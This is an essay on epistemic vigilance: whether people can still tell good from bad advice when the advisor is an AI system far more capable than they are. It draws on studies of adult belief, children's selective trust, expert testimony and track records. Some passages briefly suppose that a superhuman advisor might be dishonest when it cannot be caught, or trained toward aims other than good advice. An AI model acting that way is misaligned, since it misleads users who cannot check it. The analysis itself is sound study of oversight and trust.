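# Can people still judge advice from systems far smarter than they are?

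## What epistemic vigilance is and what a smarter advisor changes

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental mechanisms that guard people against misinformation from others. Most of what people know was told to them by other people or, more recently, by machines. They don't have time to check all of it, so they decide what to believe by weighing who is speaking, whether the claim fits what they already know, and whether the reasons are good. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gave the standard account of this process, drawing on psychology, philosophy and linguistics.

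These mechanisms developed among speakers and listeners of roughly equal ability. People now also take advice from AI systems that outperform them at a growing number of tasks. Whether the mechanisms still help people tell good advice from bad when the advisor is much more capable depends on how each one works.

### Why listeners need to be vigilant

The theory starts from a conflict of interest. Listeners benefit from information that is true and relevant, while speakers benefit from the listener's reaction, which a falsehood sometimes produces better than the truth would. If speakers misled people whenever it suited them and listeners believed everything, people would no longer benefit from listening. They would stop, and speakers would have nobody left to influence. Since people still communicate constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners must calibrate their trust well enough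 for communication to benefit both sides on average. This is an evolutionary argument that no experiment tests directly, and they call several of their own assumptions "rather speculative".

The philosopher Michaelian (2013), in *The evolution of testimony*, agreed that communication is mostly reliable but credited speakers for this. On his reading of the evidence, they mostly tell the truth, so vigilance has little left to filter out. Sperber's answer is the title of his reply, *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013). The disagreement matters more when the speaker is not human, and it comes up again below.

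People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People walk within inches of strangers and rarely think about collisions, but they keep track of where others are heading and pay closer attention when someone lurches. They can trust the crowd because everyone in it is watching too. The opposite of vigilance is blind trust, which would persist whatever the stranger did.

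Something similar happens when people interpret a single remark. Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner. Andy, who thinks Joan is an underpaid junior academic, objects that champagne is expensive. Barbara replies, "Joan has money." To understand her, Andy has to work out what she would be telling him if he believed her, which is that Joan can easily afford champagne. He adopts the claim to interpret it, but he can still reject it. Vigilance runs alongside comprehension, and he accepts the claim only if he finds no reason to doubt it.

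That last condition affects how people judge advice from a much more capable source. Maynard (2026) points out in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that vigilance is asymmetric, because people look for reasons to doubt a claim and accept it when they find none. If an advisor's bad answers gave listeners no more cause for doubt than its good ones, they would accept both, even though their vigilance was working normally.

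### The filters

People can be vigilant about the source of a claim or about its content. For Sperber and colleagues, a source must be competent, meaning that she has genuine information on the topic, and honest, or in their word benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it. Both competence and honesty vary with the subject and the occasion. Their example is again Joan, who is a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one.

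Coherence checking is the less demanding way to filter content. Understanding a sentence already calls some related beliefs to mind, so noticing a clash among them takes little extra effort. Suppose you think that Gil is a doctor, and you know that medical training takes years. If Lucy tells you that he is 22, you can doubt her or stop believing that he is a doctor, depending on how much you trust her and how sure you were about him. The source and content filters therefore constrain each other. You may give up a weakly held belief because you trust the speaker, or trust the speaker less because she contradicts a belief you hold firmly.

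The other content filter is argument. A speaker who expects disbelief can offer premises that the listener already accepts, or will take on her word, and show that the conclusion follows. If the listener sees that it does, he believes the conclusion because of the premises rather than on her authority. A distrusted source can therefore use argument to get a true claim accepted, since the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who presents it. Societies have also built their own filters, such as professional certification and peer review.

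### Are people gullible?

The claim that understanding involves only tentative acceptance conflicts with Spinoza's view that to grasp an idea is already to believe it. He thought disbelief was a second step that takes effort. Descartes, by contrast, held that people first grasp an idea and then decide whether to believe it. If Spinoza was right, interrupting people before they can reject a false idea should leave them believing it.

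Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested this on 35 students who thought they were learning Hopi words. The students read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The words were made up, so prior knowledge couldn't help. After most statements the word "true" or "false" appeared, and on some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, when the students had to press a button. Afterwards they had to say which statements had been true. The interruption made little difference to true statements, which students identified correctly 55% of the time without it and 58% with it. For false statements the figure fell from 55% to 35%, and students judged a third of the interrupted false statements to be true. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, found that distracted people used false information about a criminal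 defendant when deciding his sentence.

The Hopi statements convey very little when false, though. Someone who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor still has almost no idea what it is. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that this explained the result. They showed 20 students a series of faces, each with a statement labelled true or false of that person. Some statements, such as that the person walks barefoot to work, convey little when false. Others, such as that the person owns a television, convey a good deal when false, because people without one are unusual. Interruption made the students worse at remembering that statements of the first kind were false, but had no effect for the second kind.

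Their second experiment tested what happens at the moment of comprehension. Sixteen students read a statement such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best" and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was an English word. Students who knew that the statement was true recognised "optimist" in 626 milliseconds on average. Those who knew that it was false took 721 milliseconds, and those who did not yet know either way took 698. On Spinoza's view, the students who did not yet know should have responded about as quickly as those who knew the statement was true, but their average time was much closer to that of students who knew it was false.

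These samples are small, but a later and more careful study supports the same conclusion. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, repeated the Hopi experiment with a preregistered plan and varied how plausible the statements were. The bias towards "true" disappeared for implausible statements, which people seemed to register as false from the start. Spinoza's view still has defenders. The philosophical paper *Belief* stresses that information people take in while distracted later serves as a premise in their inferences, as a belief would. On balance, however, the evidence favours tentative acceptance wherever the listener knows something relevant or has some use for the answer. The original result seems to hold for unfamiliar claims that connect with nothing the listener knows. That should worry anyone taking advice far outside their own competence, because the claims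 they hear are much like this.

Hugo Mercier, one of the 2010 co-authors, looks beyond laboratory sentences to mass persuasion, and argues in a book that people are harder to influence than almost everyone supposes. As Maynard summarises the evidence, propaganda, advertising and religious missions have mostly failed to persuade people, with a few notable exceptions. Mercier thinks the more common mistake is to reject a valuable message, such as the case for vaccination, and that the false ideas that do spread tend to be ones people already found intuitive.

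Recent experiments with AI systems complicate this picture but don't overturn it. In British studies of political opinion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking with a model moved people 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from it, and that 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites earlier findings that attitudes shifted by ten percentage points or more, and reports sizable effects on behavior too. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which covert persuasion achieved little, while one open conversation with an AI assistant shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about half a point on a five-point scale and ten times the covert effect. The covert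 result is weaker support for Mercier than it looks, since one likely explanation is that participants seldom had a persuasive conversation.

None of this shows how good the filters are. Persuasion experiments measure how much people change their minds, but a vigilant listener should change their mind after hearing a good argument. A population that rejects all propaganda may also be rejecting all public health advice.

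### Measuring whether a filter works

The relevant measure here is discrimination, the share of good advice a listener accepts minus the share of bad advice they accept. The table uses invented numbers for an advisor that gives 100 good answers and 100 bad ones.

| Listener | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Believes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
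| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Trusting but alert | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Wary and alert | 55 | 5 | 50 |

A listener who trusts everything and one who trusts nothing both score zero, because neither distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The two alert listeners score the same even though one accepts 140 answers and the other 60. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, makes a similar distinction using terms from signal detection theory, the study of how observers pick out a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person tells sound output from unsound, and the criterion is how readily they trust in general. The dispute over gullibility has largely been about the criterion.

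A filter survives a gap in ability if discrimination stays clearly above zero when the advisor is far more capable than the listener. This criterion tests the filter but doesn't by itself determine what a listener should do. If an advisor gives 2,000 answers and 99% of them are right, a listener who believes everything accepts all 20 bad answers. The trusting but alert listener rejects 11 of the bad answers, but also 99 good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does. The listener who believes everything also can't notice if the advisor gets worse.

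### What a smarter advisor changes

The 2010 theory assumes that other people are "mistaken no more often than we are", a premise that hardly needed arguing for at the time. Sperber and colleagues reason that "we" and "they" are the same people, and that others know things we don't. We would therefore benefit from relying on their competence, even blindly, and the serious danger in testimony is dishonesty. Michaelian quotes this passage and agrees, adding that false beliefs are generally bad for survival, so people can't be all that incompetent.

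An advisor far more capable than its listener breaks this symmetry in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is that the advisor is right more often. Suppose a listener gets 70% of two-choice questions right, and an advisor does no better and makes errors independent of the listener's. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. If the advisor's accuracy rises to 95% and the listener's stays at 70%, the advisor is right in about 89% of their disagreements. A listener who accepts only answers he already agrees with still accepts 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, so his ability to tell them apart, measured by the gap between those rates, is still 40 points. But he now rejects about eight good answers for every bad one, compared with one for every bad one when the advisor was no better than he was.

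The other change is that the questions get harder. A more capable advisor is most useful on questions where the listener's own judgement is poor. If his accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, the same rule has him accept half of the good answers and half of the bad. His discrimination is then zero, and this time his own judgement holds no information for him to use. He may still have done nothing unreasonable. Kubsch counts a reader as well calibrated if they trust a claim they know of no reason to doubt, even when the claim turns out to be wrong. If the advisor is far enough ahead, a person could meet that standard every time and still be unable to tell good advice from bad.

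An advisor's greater intelligence does not make its honesty any safer to assume. If Sperber is right that speakers are honest largely because listeners might catch them lying, a speaker whom the listener could never catch has much less reason to be honest. If Michaelian is right that human honesty comes mostly from elsewhere, we would need a separate reason to expect it from a machine. The usual signs of competence also become less reliable. Maynard observes that fluent, well-organised speech on a hard subject normally shows that a person has thought about it, whereas a language model produces the same polish whether its answer is accurate or invented. He presents this as a hypothesis and allows that people may learn to discount fluency as they once learned to discount advertising.

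How much this matters depends on what the listener can still check, which separates three kinds of competence gap. In the first, the listener can check the answer itself, as with the combination to a safe, which is hard to find but easy to test. However clever the advisor is, a listener willing to make the effort can then tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. In the second, the listener can check only the argument, as a judge does with a legal brief or a mathematician with a colleague's proof, so the result depends on whether he would spot an error in it. In the third, he can check neither, for example because the outcome is decades away and the reasoning uses concepts he doesn't have. Content vigilance can't help him there, and he can only judge the advisor. The kind of gap depends on both the listener and the question, so a patient and a specialist who read the same diagnosis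 may face different ones.

The AI systems of late 2026 present all three gaps at once, because their abilities are uneven. They are strongest where answers are easy to check, as with code that either passes its tests or fails them, and they have proved theorems that had been open for decades, often in a form that a computer can verify. When a proof is written in ordinary prose, a trained reader can check only the argument, and most other people can check neither the argument nor the answer. Yet the same kind of system can fail at things that a schoolchild could look up. Kubsch cites an audit that found 44.5% of the references were fabricated in research proposals that a frontier model drafted without grounding in the literature. He also cites physicians who judged 5% to 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions unsafe. The patients who ask such questions mostly cannot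 tell which answers are unsafe. On long-range questions of policy or strategy, it is hard even to establish whether these systems outdo human experts, because the experts have no quick way to check the answers either.

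## How young children judge adults who know more

Every adult spent years as a child talking with more capable people. A three-year-old knows far less than her parents about nearly everything they tell her, and she can't look most of it up. Yet small children don't quite believe everything or pick their beliefs at random, as they would have to if epistemic vigilance worked only between equals. Sperber and colleagues point out that 16-month-olds notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and that two-year-olds often try to correct statements they think are false.

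In those cases the child already knows the answer. It is harder for her to judge what an adult tells her about a word she has never heard. Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024) write in *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust* that a novice who can't tell whether the content is reliable has to judge whether the source is. An adult who asks an AI system about something far outside his competence is in much the same position.

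### Choosing between two speakers

Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, ran an early version of what became the standard experiment. Two people name objects the child knows, and one of them gets the names wrong. Then both name an object the child has never seen, each using a different made-up word, and the child decides which word to learn. The three- and four-year-olds who could say consistently which speaker had been reliable preferred that speaker's new words. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, tested 119 preschoolers in three experiments. The four-year-olds preferred the accurate speaker to the inaccurate one, but the three-year-olds did not. The younger children did better when the other speaker admitted not knowing what things were called.

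In real life, few informants are always right or always wrong. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, therefore varied how often each speaker made mistakes. They showed short films to 41 children at a child-care centre in Buffalo, New York. In the films, a man showed two women in different coloured shirts four familiar objects, such as a ball or a shoe, and asked each woman what they were called. The children then saw four objects they didn't know. One was the flapper from a toilet, which one woman called a "fep" and the other a "riff". Before the women named each unfamiliar object, the experimenter asked the child which woman they would like to ask about it. Afterwards, the experimenter asked what the child thought it was called.

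Each child saw three films, with a different pair of women in each. The table shows how often the children accepted the new name given by the more accurate woman; guessing would give 50%.

| Familiar objects named correctly, out of four | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| One woman 4, the other 0 | 67% | 88% |
| One woman 4, the other 1 | 68% | 80% |
| One woman 3, the other 0 | 50% | 80% |

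The three-year-olds lost their preference as soon as the better speaker had made a single mistake. When the experimenter asked which woman was "not very good" at answering, some said both were. Pasquini and her colleagues infer that children of this age distrust anyone who has made an error. The four-year-olds seemed to be comparing error rates, but they could have got the same results by following two crude rules, trusting anyone who is always right and distrusting anyone who is always wrong. So the researchers ran a second experiment with 57 children, in which one woman named three of the four objects correctly and the other named one. Neither rule applies to these speakers. The four-year-olds still accepted the better speaker's names more often than chance, although they showed no preference about whom to ask. The three-year-olds showed no preference on either question.

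We can calculate discrimination from these figures. A child who accepts the better speaker's word 88% of the time accepts the worse speaker's word 12% of the time, a difference of 76 points. For three-year-olds watching the same film, the difference is 34 points, and it falls to zero once the better speaker has made a mistake. Nobody's name for the toilet flapper was true, so "good advice" here only means advice from the person with the better record. The experiment shows that children use a record, but not whether using it would lead them to the truth.

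Still, the children's method is clever. They test speakers on objects they can name themselves, such as shoes and balls, and use the results to decide whom to trust about objects they can't, such as flappers. This lets a listener screen a speaker who knows more than she does without understanding the subject. The method depends on mistakes about easy things predicting mistakes about hard things. That assumption is reasonable for a woman who calls a shoe a truck, but much less obviously so for a machine.

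The children also didn't need to understand why people make mistakes. Pasquini and her colleagues gave each child a crayon box with birthday candles inside and asked what a friend who had never seen it would expect to find. Eighteen children got every question of this kind wrong, which suggests that they had little grasp of false belief. As a group, they still preferred the more accurate speaker more often than chance would predict, except in the film where both speakers had made errors. This is mildly encouraging for the many adults who don't know how a language model produces its answers, because it suggests that people can notice a source's mistakes without understanding what causes them.

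Adults would do well to avoid the three-year-olds' rule, though. Every AI system makes some mistakes, so a person who dismisses any system that has made a silly one can't use track records to choose between two systems. He would do no better than chance (50%), like the three-year-olds in the last row.

Corriveau and Harris found that three- and four-year-olds who had learned which speaker was more accurate still trusted that speaker the next day and the next week. Sobel and Finiasz, in *How Children Learn From Others*, reviewed 63 papers covering 6,525 participants and concluded that even the youngest children studied learned words selectively. Children's explicit understanding that competence is a sign of reliability took longer to develop.

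### One speaker who keeps misleading

Young children do much worse when there is only one speaker. *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They're Told*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment by Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his students. An adult hid a sticker under one of two coloured cups while a three-year-old watched for clues. She then falsely told some children that the sticker was under the other cup, while for others she silently put an arrow on that cup. Each child played eight rounds and could keep any stickers they found. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to ignore it, but nine of the 16 who heard the adult's claim looked where she told them to in all eight rounds and never found a sticker.

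Warning the children doesn't seem to help much either. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes a similar game by Couillard and Woodward. The experimenters called the misleading adult "tricky" and told the children that she would keep the sticker if they lost. Even after ten rounds, each ending with the experimenters revealing where the sticker was, the youngest children had not learned to choose the bowl she wasn't pointing at.

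Children of the same age can be choosy about whom they believe in one experiment and do very badly in another. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) call the overall picture puzzling and seemingly incoherent. Part of the explanation is that the tasks make different demands. With two speakers, a child can doubt one simply by believing the other, but with only one she has to treat the claim as false and work out what is true instead.

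Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, tested these demands separately in three studies of children aged three to five. In the first, even three-year-olds preferred the word of a kind speaker to that of a mean one. In the second, the experimenters called the speaker a liar, and only children aged four or older understood that the speaker's statement was false. In the third, the experimenters said that the speaker intended to deceive the child. Children began to recognise the lie at around four and kept improving through their fifth and sixth years. A child can therefore prefer nice people well before she understands how a nasty one might deceive her. That preference gives her some protection when a nice person is available, but it doesn't protect her from a liar who seems nice.

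Why three-year-olds fail the one-speaker games is less settled. Mascaro and Morin doubt that they lack the self-control to resist a confident adult, because three-year-olds readily reject a confident statement that contradicts what they can see or remember, and because five studies by Heyman and colleagues found no robust link between self-control and vigilance towards deception. Missing concepts don't seem to explain the failure either. Two-year-olds misname things as a joke, and three-year-olds tell fibs to hide what they have done or to be polite, so they evidently know that words can be false and can change what people think. Mascaro and Morin conclude that three-year-olds have most of the necessary abilities but don't use them, because they expect communication to be honest. They give the example of hide-and-seek, in which three-year-olds announce where they are going to hide, or tell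 the others where to go when they are the seeker, and still enjoy the game.

This is an argument by elimination, and Mascaro and Morin allow that self-control plays some part. The contrast between speech and arrows may also have another explanation. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* points out that a child misled by a signal can either stop trusting the person or keep trusting her and decide that the signal meant something else. An arrow on a cup could mean "not this one", but "the sticker is under the yellow cup" is hard to reinterpret that way. If the children who learned not to follow the arrow had reinterpreted it, they may have been no more suspicious than the rest.

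If the explanation from expectation is right, it is the more worrying one for adults. Adults know what a lie is and can usually resist a confident speaker, but they may not think to do so with an assistant that has been helpful every day for a year.

### Germs and the Tooth Fairy

Children can see cups and toilet flappers, but they also learn about things that neither they nor most of the adults around them have ever observed. In those areas, they have no familiar cases to test anyone on. Paul Harris, a developmental psychologist at Harvard who co-authored several of the studies above, investigated this with Melissa Koenig by asking children whether various things exist and how sure they were.

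The children were very sure about germs, though they readily admitted that they didn't know what germs look like (Harvard Gazette, 2004). They were somewhat less certain about God and the Tooth Fairy, and they knew that mermaids and monsters don't exist. In Live Science's *How Children Learn About God and Science*, Harris offered a possible reason for the difference between germs and God. Adults take germs for granted when they talk, and nobody says "I believe in germs". Adults assert God's existence more strenuously, which may itself raise doubts.

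If Harris is right, children can tell from adults' tone how much a claim is disputed among people who know more than they do. This cue is only as reliable as the adults are. Children raised by people who spoke of witches the way we speak of germs would presumably be just as sure that witches exist. The cue works in the communities Harris studied because adults there are casual mostly about things that are well established. A language model can sound just as assured when its answer is invented, so a listener can't assume that its tone carries the same information.

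### When the speaker is a machine

Since 2024, several research groups have repeated the word-learning experiments with robots and voice assistants. They broadly agree that children keep track of a machine's accuracy, but disagree about whether children start out favouring people or machines.

Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a person and a robot naming things. The children preferred whichever had been right before, but when both had been right, they tended to prefer the robot. They were also more inclined to think that the person made mistakes on purpose than that the robot did. The study took place online, and a talking robot is a novelty, so the preference might fade in a classroom that has had one for a year.

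Li and Yow, in Singapore, gave each child only one informant, either a person or a small humanoid robot. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, children aged three to five accepted new words from an informant with a good record. Those under about four and a half were more willing to accept words from an inaccurate person than from an inaccurate robot, while older children rejected both. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, found a similar age difference using gestures instead of speech. Three-year-olds hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent human, while five-year-olds sided with the accurate informant.

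In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, about four years old on average, to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or person. The children trusted the accurate machines and distrusted the inaccurate ones, but they trusted people in general, including those who had just been getting things wrong. They judged machines better than people because they didn't give machines the goodwill that weakens their judgement of a person.

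This advantage may not last. Geng and her colleagues found that children's beliefs about the informant's agency, roughly whether it has a mind of its own, partly explained differences in how much they trusted voice assistants. Children might therefore be as lenient with a machine that seems more like a person as they are with people. Adults may be more lenient than children. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults played a word-guessing game with a human or robot partner who gave a run of right answers, then wrong ones. The older children trusted their partners less than the younger children and the adults did, and they became still more sceptical after errors.

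Studies of older children and teenagers mostly ask whom they would consult, which is a different question. Murugavel and Girouard, in *Children’s Trust in AI Chatbots*, asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 to choose between pairs of sources for questions about their own health. The children chose a doctor over a chatbot 98% of the time, but an ordinary adult over a chatbot only 60% of the time. In Colombia, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 undergraduates, average age 19, to choose among five possible guides in thirty situations. The students picked an adult in 35% of cases and an AI system in 28%. They chose AI more often than people for factual matters, such as the year the light bulb was invented, and people more often for social and moral ones. Students who trusted people less were more likely to pick AI. Teenagers are more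 likely than their parents to think that AI could advise them better than family or friends, according to PsyPost's *Adolescents with high emotional intelligence are less likely to trust AI*.

These choices look sensible, since doctors do know more about health than grown-ups in general, and a chatbot is a good place to ask about light bulbs. But participants in these studies didn't then have to tell their chosen source's good answers from its bad ones, so the studies don't show how well they could do that. In a study of websites described in The Psychologist, Brown and Gummerum (2025) found that adolescents seemed to get better with age at spotting inaccurate sources, but some justified their trust by claiming to recognise a site that the researchers had made up.

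### What protects a child, and what protects an adult

At the end of Jaswal's game, the experimenter gave the children all the stickers, whether or not they had found any. Trusting three-year-olds have similar protection in everyday life, so they can manage with weak filters for judging what adults tell them. Whether their situation is comparable to that of an adult advised by a much smarter machine depends on whether the adult has the same protection.

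Most of a young child's informants want her to do well. Sperber and colleagues cite parents teaching their own children as speakers who would gain nothing by misleading them. Jaswal describes the bias to believe speech as a shortcut that works because caregivers mostly tell children what they believe. Mascaro and Morin add that vigilance grows as children become more independent and have to deal with their peers, which is about when they need it. According to *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, children begin to mistrust people who stand to gain at their expense, such as opponents in a game, by around age five.

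An adult can't take this protection for granted with an AI system. The company that sells it wants satisfied customers, which only partly overlaps with wanting them to get good advice, and the system itself may have been trained to aim at something else. Even perfect goodwill would protect him only from lies, not from sincere mistakes like the bad medical advice that many loving parents have passed on to their children.

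A child can also compare what her mother, brother and teacher tell her, and the experiments suggest that she judges best when she can make such comparisons. An adult has some of this protection, because he can ask a second system or a human expert. But the four-year-olds could tell which of the two women was more reliable because they already knew what a shoe was. If an adult can't assess either advisor on anything related to his question, he can conclude from their disagreement that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. If both learned from the same material and make the same mistakes, they may not disagree at all.

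Children's mistaken beliefs tend not to last, because within years they know roughly what their parents know and can re-examine what they were told. This is how they stop believing in the Tooth Fairy. The process is slower and less tidy than this suggests. In *The Quest for Truth*, a 2025 study of how children respond to surprising claims, many of the children who had tested a claim and found it false still endorsed it afterwards (29% with one kind of experimenter and 43% with another). Some may have known better and agreed out of politeness. Even so, the gap in knowledge between child and parent closes without anyone having to design a way to close it.

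The gap between an adult and a far more capable machine doesn't close with age, and it widens if the machine improves faster than he learns. He can still wait to see how certain kinds of advice turn out, study a subject until he can follow the reasoning, or have a computer check a proof. Unlike a four-year-old, he also knows that a fluent speaker can be wrong, and he can keep a written score over hundreds of answers instead of remembering four. These methods help most with questions whose answers eventually become known. With advice about the distant future, or advice that rests on ideas he will never master, he has to decide what to believe, as a child does, but he will never be able to find out whether he was right.

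## Judging an advisor by its track record

The four-year-olds who tested speakers on shoes and balls relied on a track record, meaning past answers that someone has checked. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether adults can judge specialists in the same way. He considers a novice who must choose between two experts who contradict each other, and who has no opinions on the subject that he trusts. Plato raised the problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

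Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might have: the experts' arguments, how far other experts agree with each of them, their credentials and ratings, what each stands to gain, and how often each has been right before. Goldman thinks the track record may be the best of these. The arguments usually rest on premises that the novice can't assess. Agreement and credentials come from other experts, whom the novice would also have to judge. If an expert has something to gain, the novice has a reason to discount her word, but that doesn't show she is wrong.

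Goldman argues that a novice can sometimes use an expert's track record even if he couldn't assess her claims when she made them, because a claim can be beyond him at one time and easy to check at another. When Goldman was writing, hardly anyone could judge the claim that there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a family that has no idea how to mend its air conditioner can tell whether the repair worked.

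Lucky guesses don't explain much of this success. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who landed a spacecraft on the moon had to choose among countless sequences of steps. Someone who keeps getting such things right must know something the novice doesn't, even if the novice can't say what. Experts who have proved themselves can train other people and vouch for them. But Goldman admits that novices seldom have the records they need. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

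A track record is easier to compile for an AI system, since anyone can ask it hundreds of old questions and compare the answers with what happened. Checking an outcome takes no more skill when the advisor is brilliant, so the method can still work when the advisor is far more capable than the listener. But a track record doesn't show which of an advisor's answers are wrong, so a listener who accepts them all because the record is good still has a discrimination of zero, meaning he doesn't separate good advice from bad. The record helps him do that only if he uses it to choose between advisors, or between subjects on which the same advisor does well and badly.

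### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an advisor gets a fraction *p* of its answers wrong, at random. The chance that *n* answers in a row are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After seeing *n* right answers in a row, statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. The highest error rate they can't rule out solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *n* is large, this rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

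| Right answers in a row, with no mistakes | Highest error rate not ruled out | Time needed at ten checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 | 3 days |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 | 1 month |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | over 8 years |

A single mistake among 300 answers raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. A limit this low is good enough for film recommendations, but not for advice where one mistake could kill someone. An advisor that makes one disastrous mistake in every 10,000 answers would have a 97% chance of getting through 300 checks without making one.

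The formula assumes that the checker notices every mistake. If he notices only half of them, a clean run of 300 puts the upper limit on the error rate at 2%, and if he notices none, he learns nothing from it. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024) that people checking language models' answers often overlooked errors on difficult questions. A track record is therefore likely to understate the error rate most on the hardest questions.

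The advisor also has to stay the same while the listener is compiling its track record. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P. D. Magnus points out that developers may alter a chatbot between conversations. If a notorious wrong answer disappears, users can't tell whether the developers have improved the system in general or patched only that answer. Even an unchanged system can perform differently from one run to the next. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 evaluation of language models as tools for medical assessment, ran twelve models three times each. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed outright on at least one run. Someone who tested those models only once, on a good run, would have ranked them among the best.

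### From checked questions to unchecked ones

A more serious problem is that the formula applies only to questions like those in the sample, while people need advice on questions whose answers they haven't checked. A human advisor's record on checked questions is usually a good guide to how they will do on unchecked ones because, as Magnus explains, it would be a coincidence if someone's knowledge ended exactly where yours does.

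He found that this reasoning failed with ChatGPT in 2023. When he asked it about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science that only a handful of papers mention by that name, it replied that it had no information. When he asked first about inductive risk, a closely related and much-discussed topic, its answers could be pretty good. But when he then asked how inductive risk related to the thesis, it wrote several paragraphs that were often terrible. He could not tell from the good answers that bad ones would follow, and asking about inductive risk first seems to have helped produce the bad ones.

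Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from a model's answers. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

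A more capable model can give people worse results if its abilities don't match their expectations. Vafa and colleagues imagine two systems that are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Users may soon learn to give the first system only arithmetic. If they see the second solve a multivariable problem, they may trust it with all of mathematics and get wrong answers to questions they would never have given the first.

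The researchers then looked for this effect in eight real models, using a statistical model of the survey responses to predict what people would believe. GPT-4, the most capable, matched people's expectations best when they were willing to use a model they thought more likely right than wrong. It matched them worst when mistakes were serious enough that people would want to be 99% sure. At that level, the score is roughly how much people would doubt the answers that turn out wrong. The difference was small, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the much weaker Alpaca 0.392. The comparison shows that GPT-4's greater ability did not help people anticipate its mistakes, and it is weak evidence that GPT-4 misled them more.

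Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people misjudge AI because they expect it to find the same things difficult as humans do. ChatGPT answered 82% of 414 school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 67% for people, and its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, and they lowered their opinion of it more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

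Experience didn't fully correct this. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between giving a problem to a person or to the AI, and learned after each whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best strategy was to give the AI only the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants were giving it both kinds at the end, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that some people will misjudge an advisor that seems human even after seeing a fairly long record of its performance.

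People can also infer too much from an advisor's mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some answers from a parenting chatbot that were all about equally useless. Some were further than others from anything a sensible person would have said, as advice on baby food would be in reply to a question about car seats. Those answers reduced trust by 75% more than the other useless ones, even though most of the chatbot's answers were very helpful. The parents behaved a little like the three-year-olds who gave up on any speaker who had made a mistake.

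Other studies had similar findings. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people predicted other people's choices considerably more accurately than generative AI's. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers resemble human ones, researchers, too, can come to expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would.

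People are right to think that difficulty matters. Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing, and almost all did worse on questions that people find harder.

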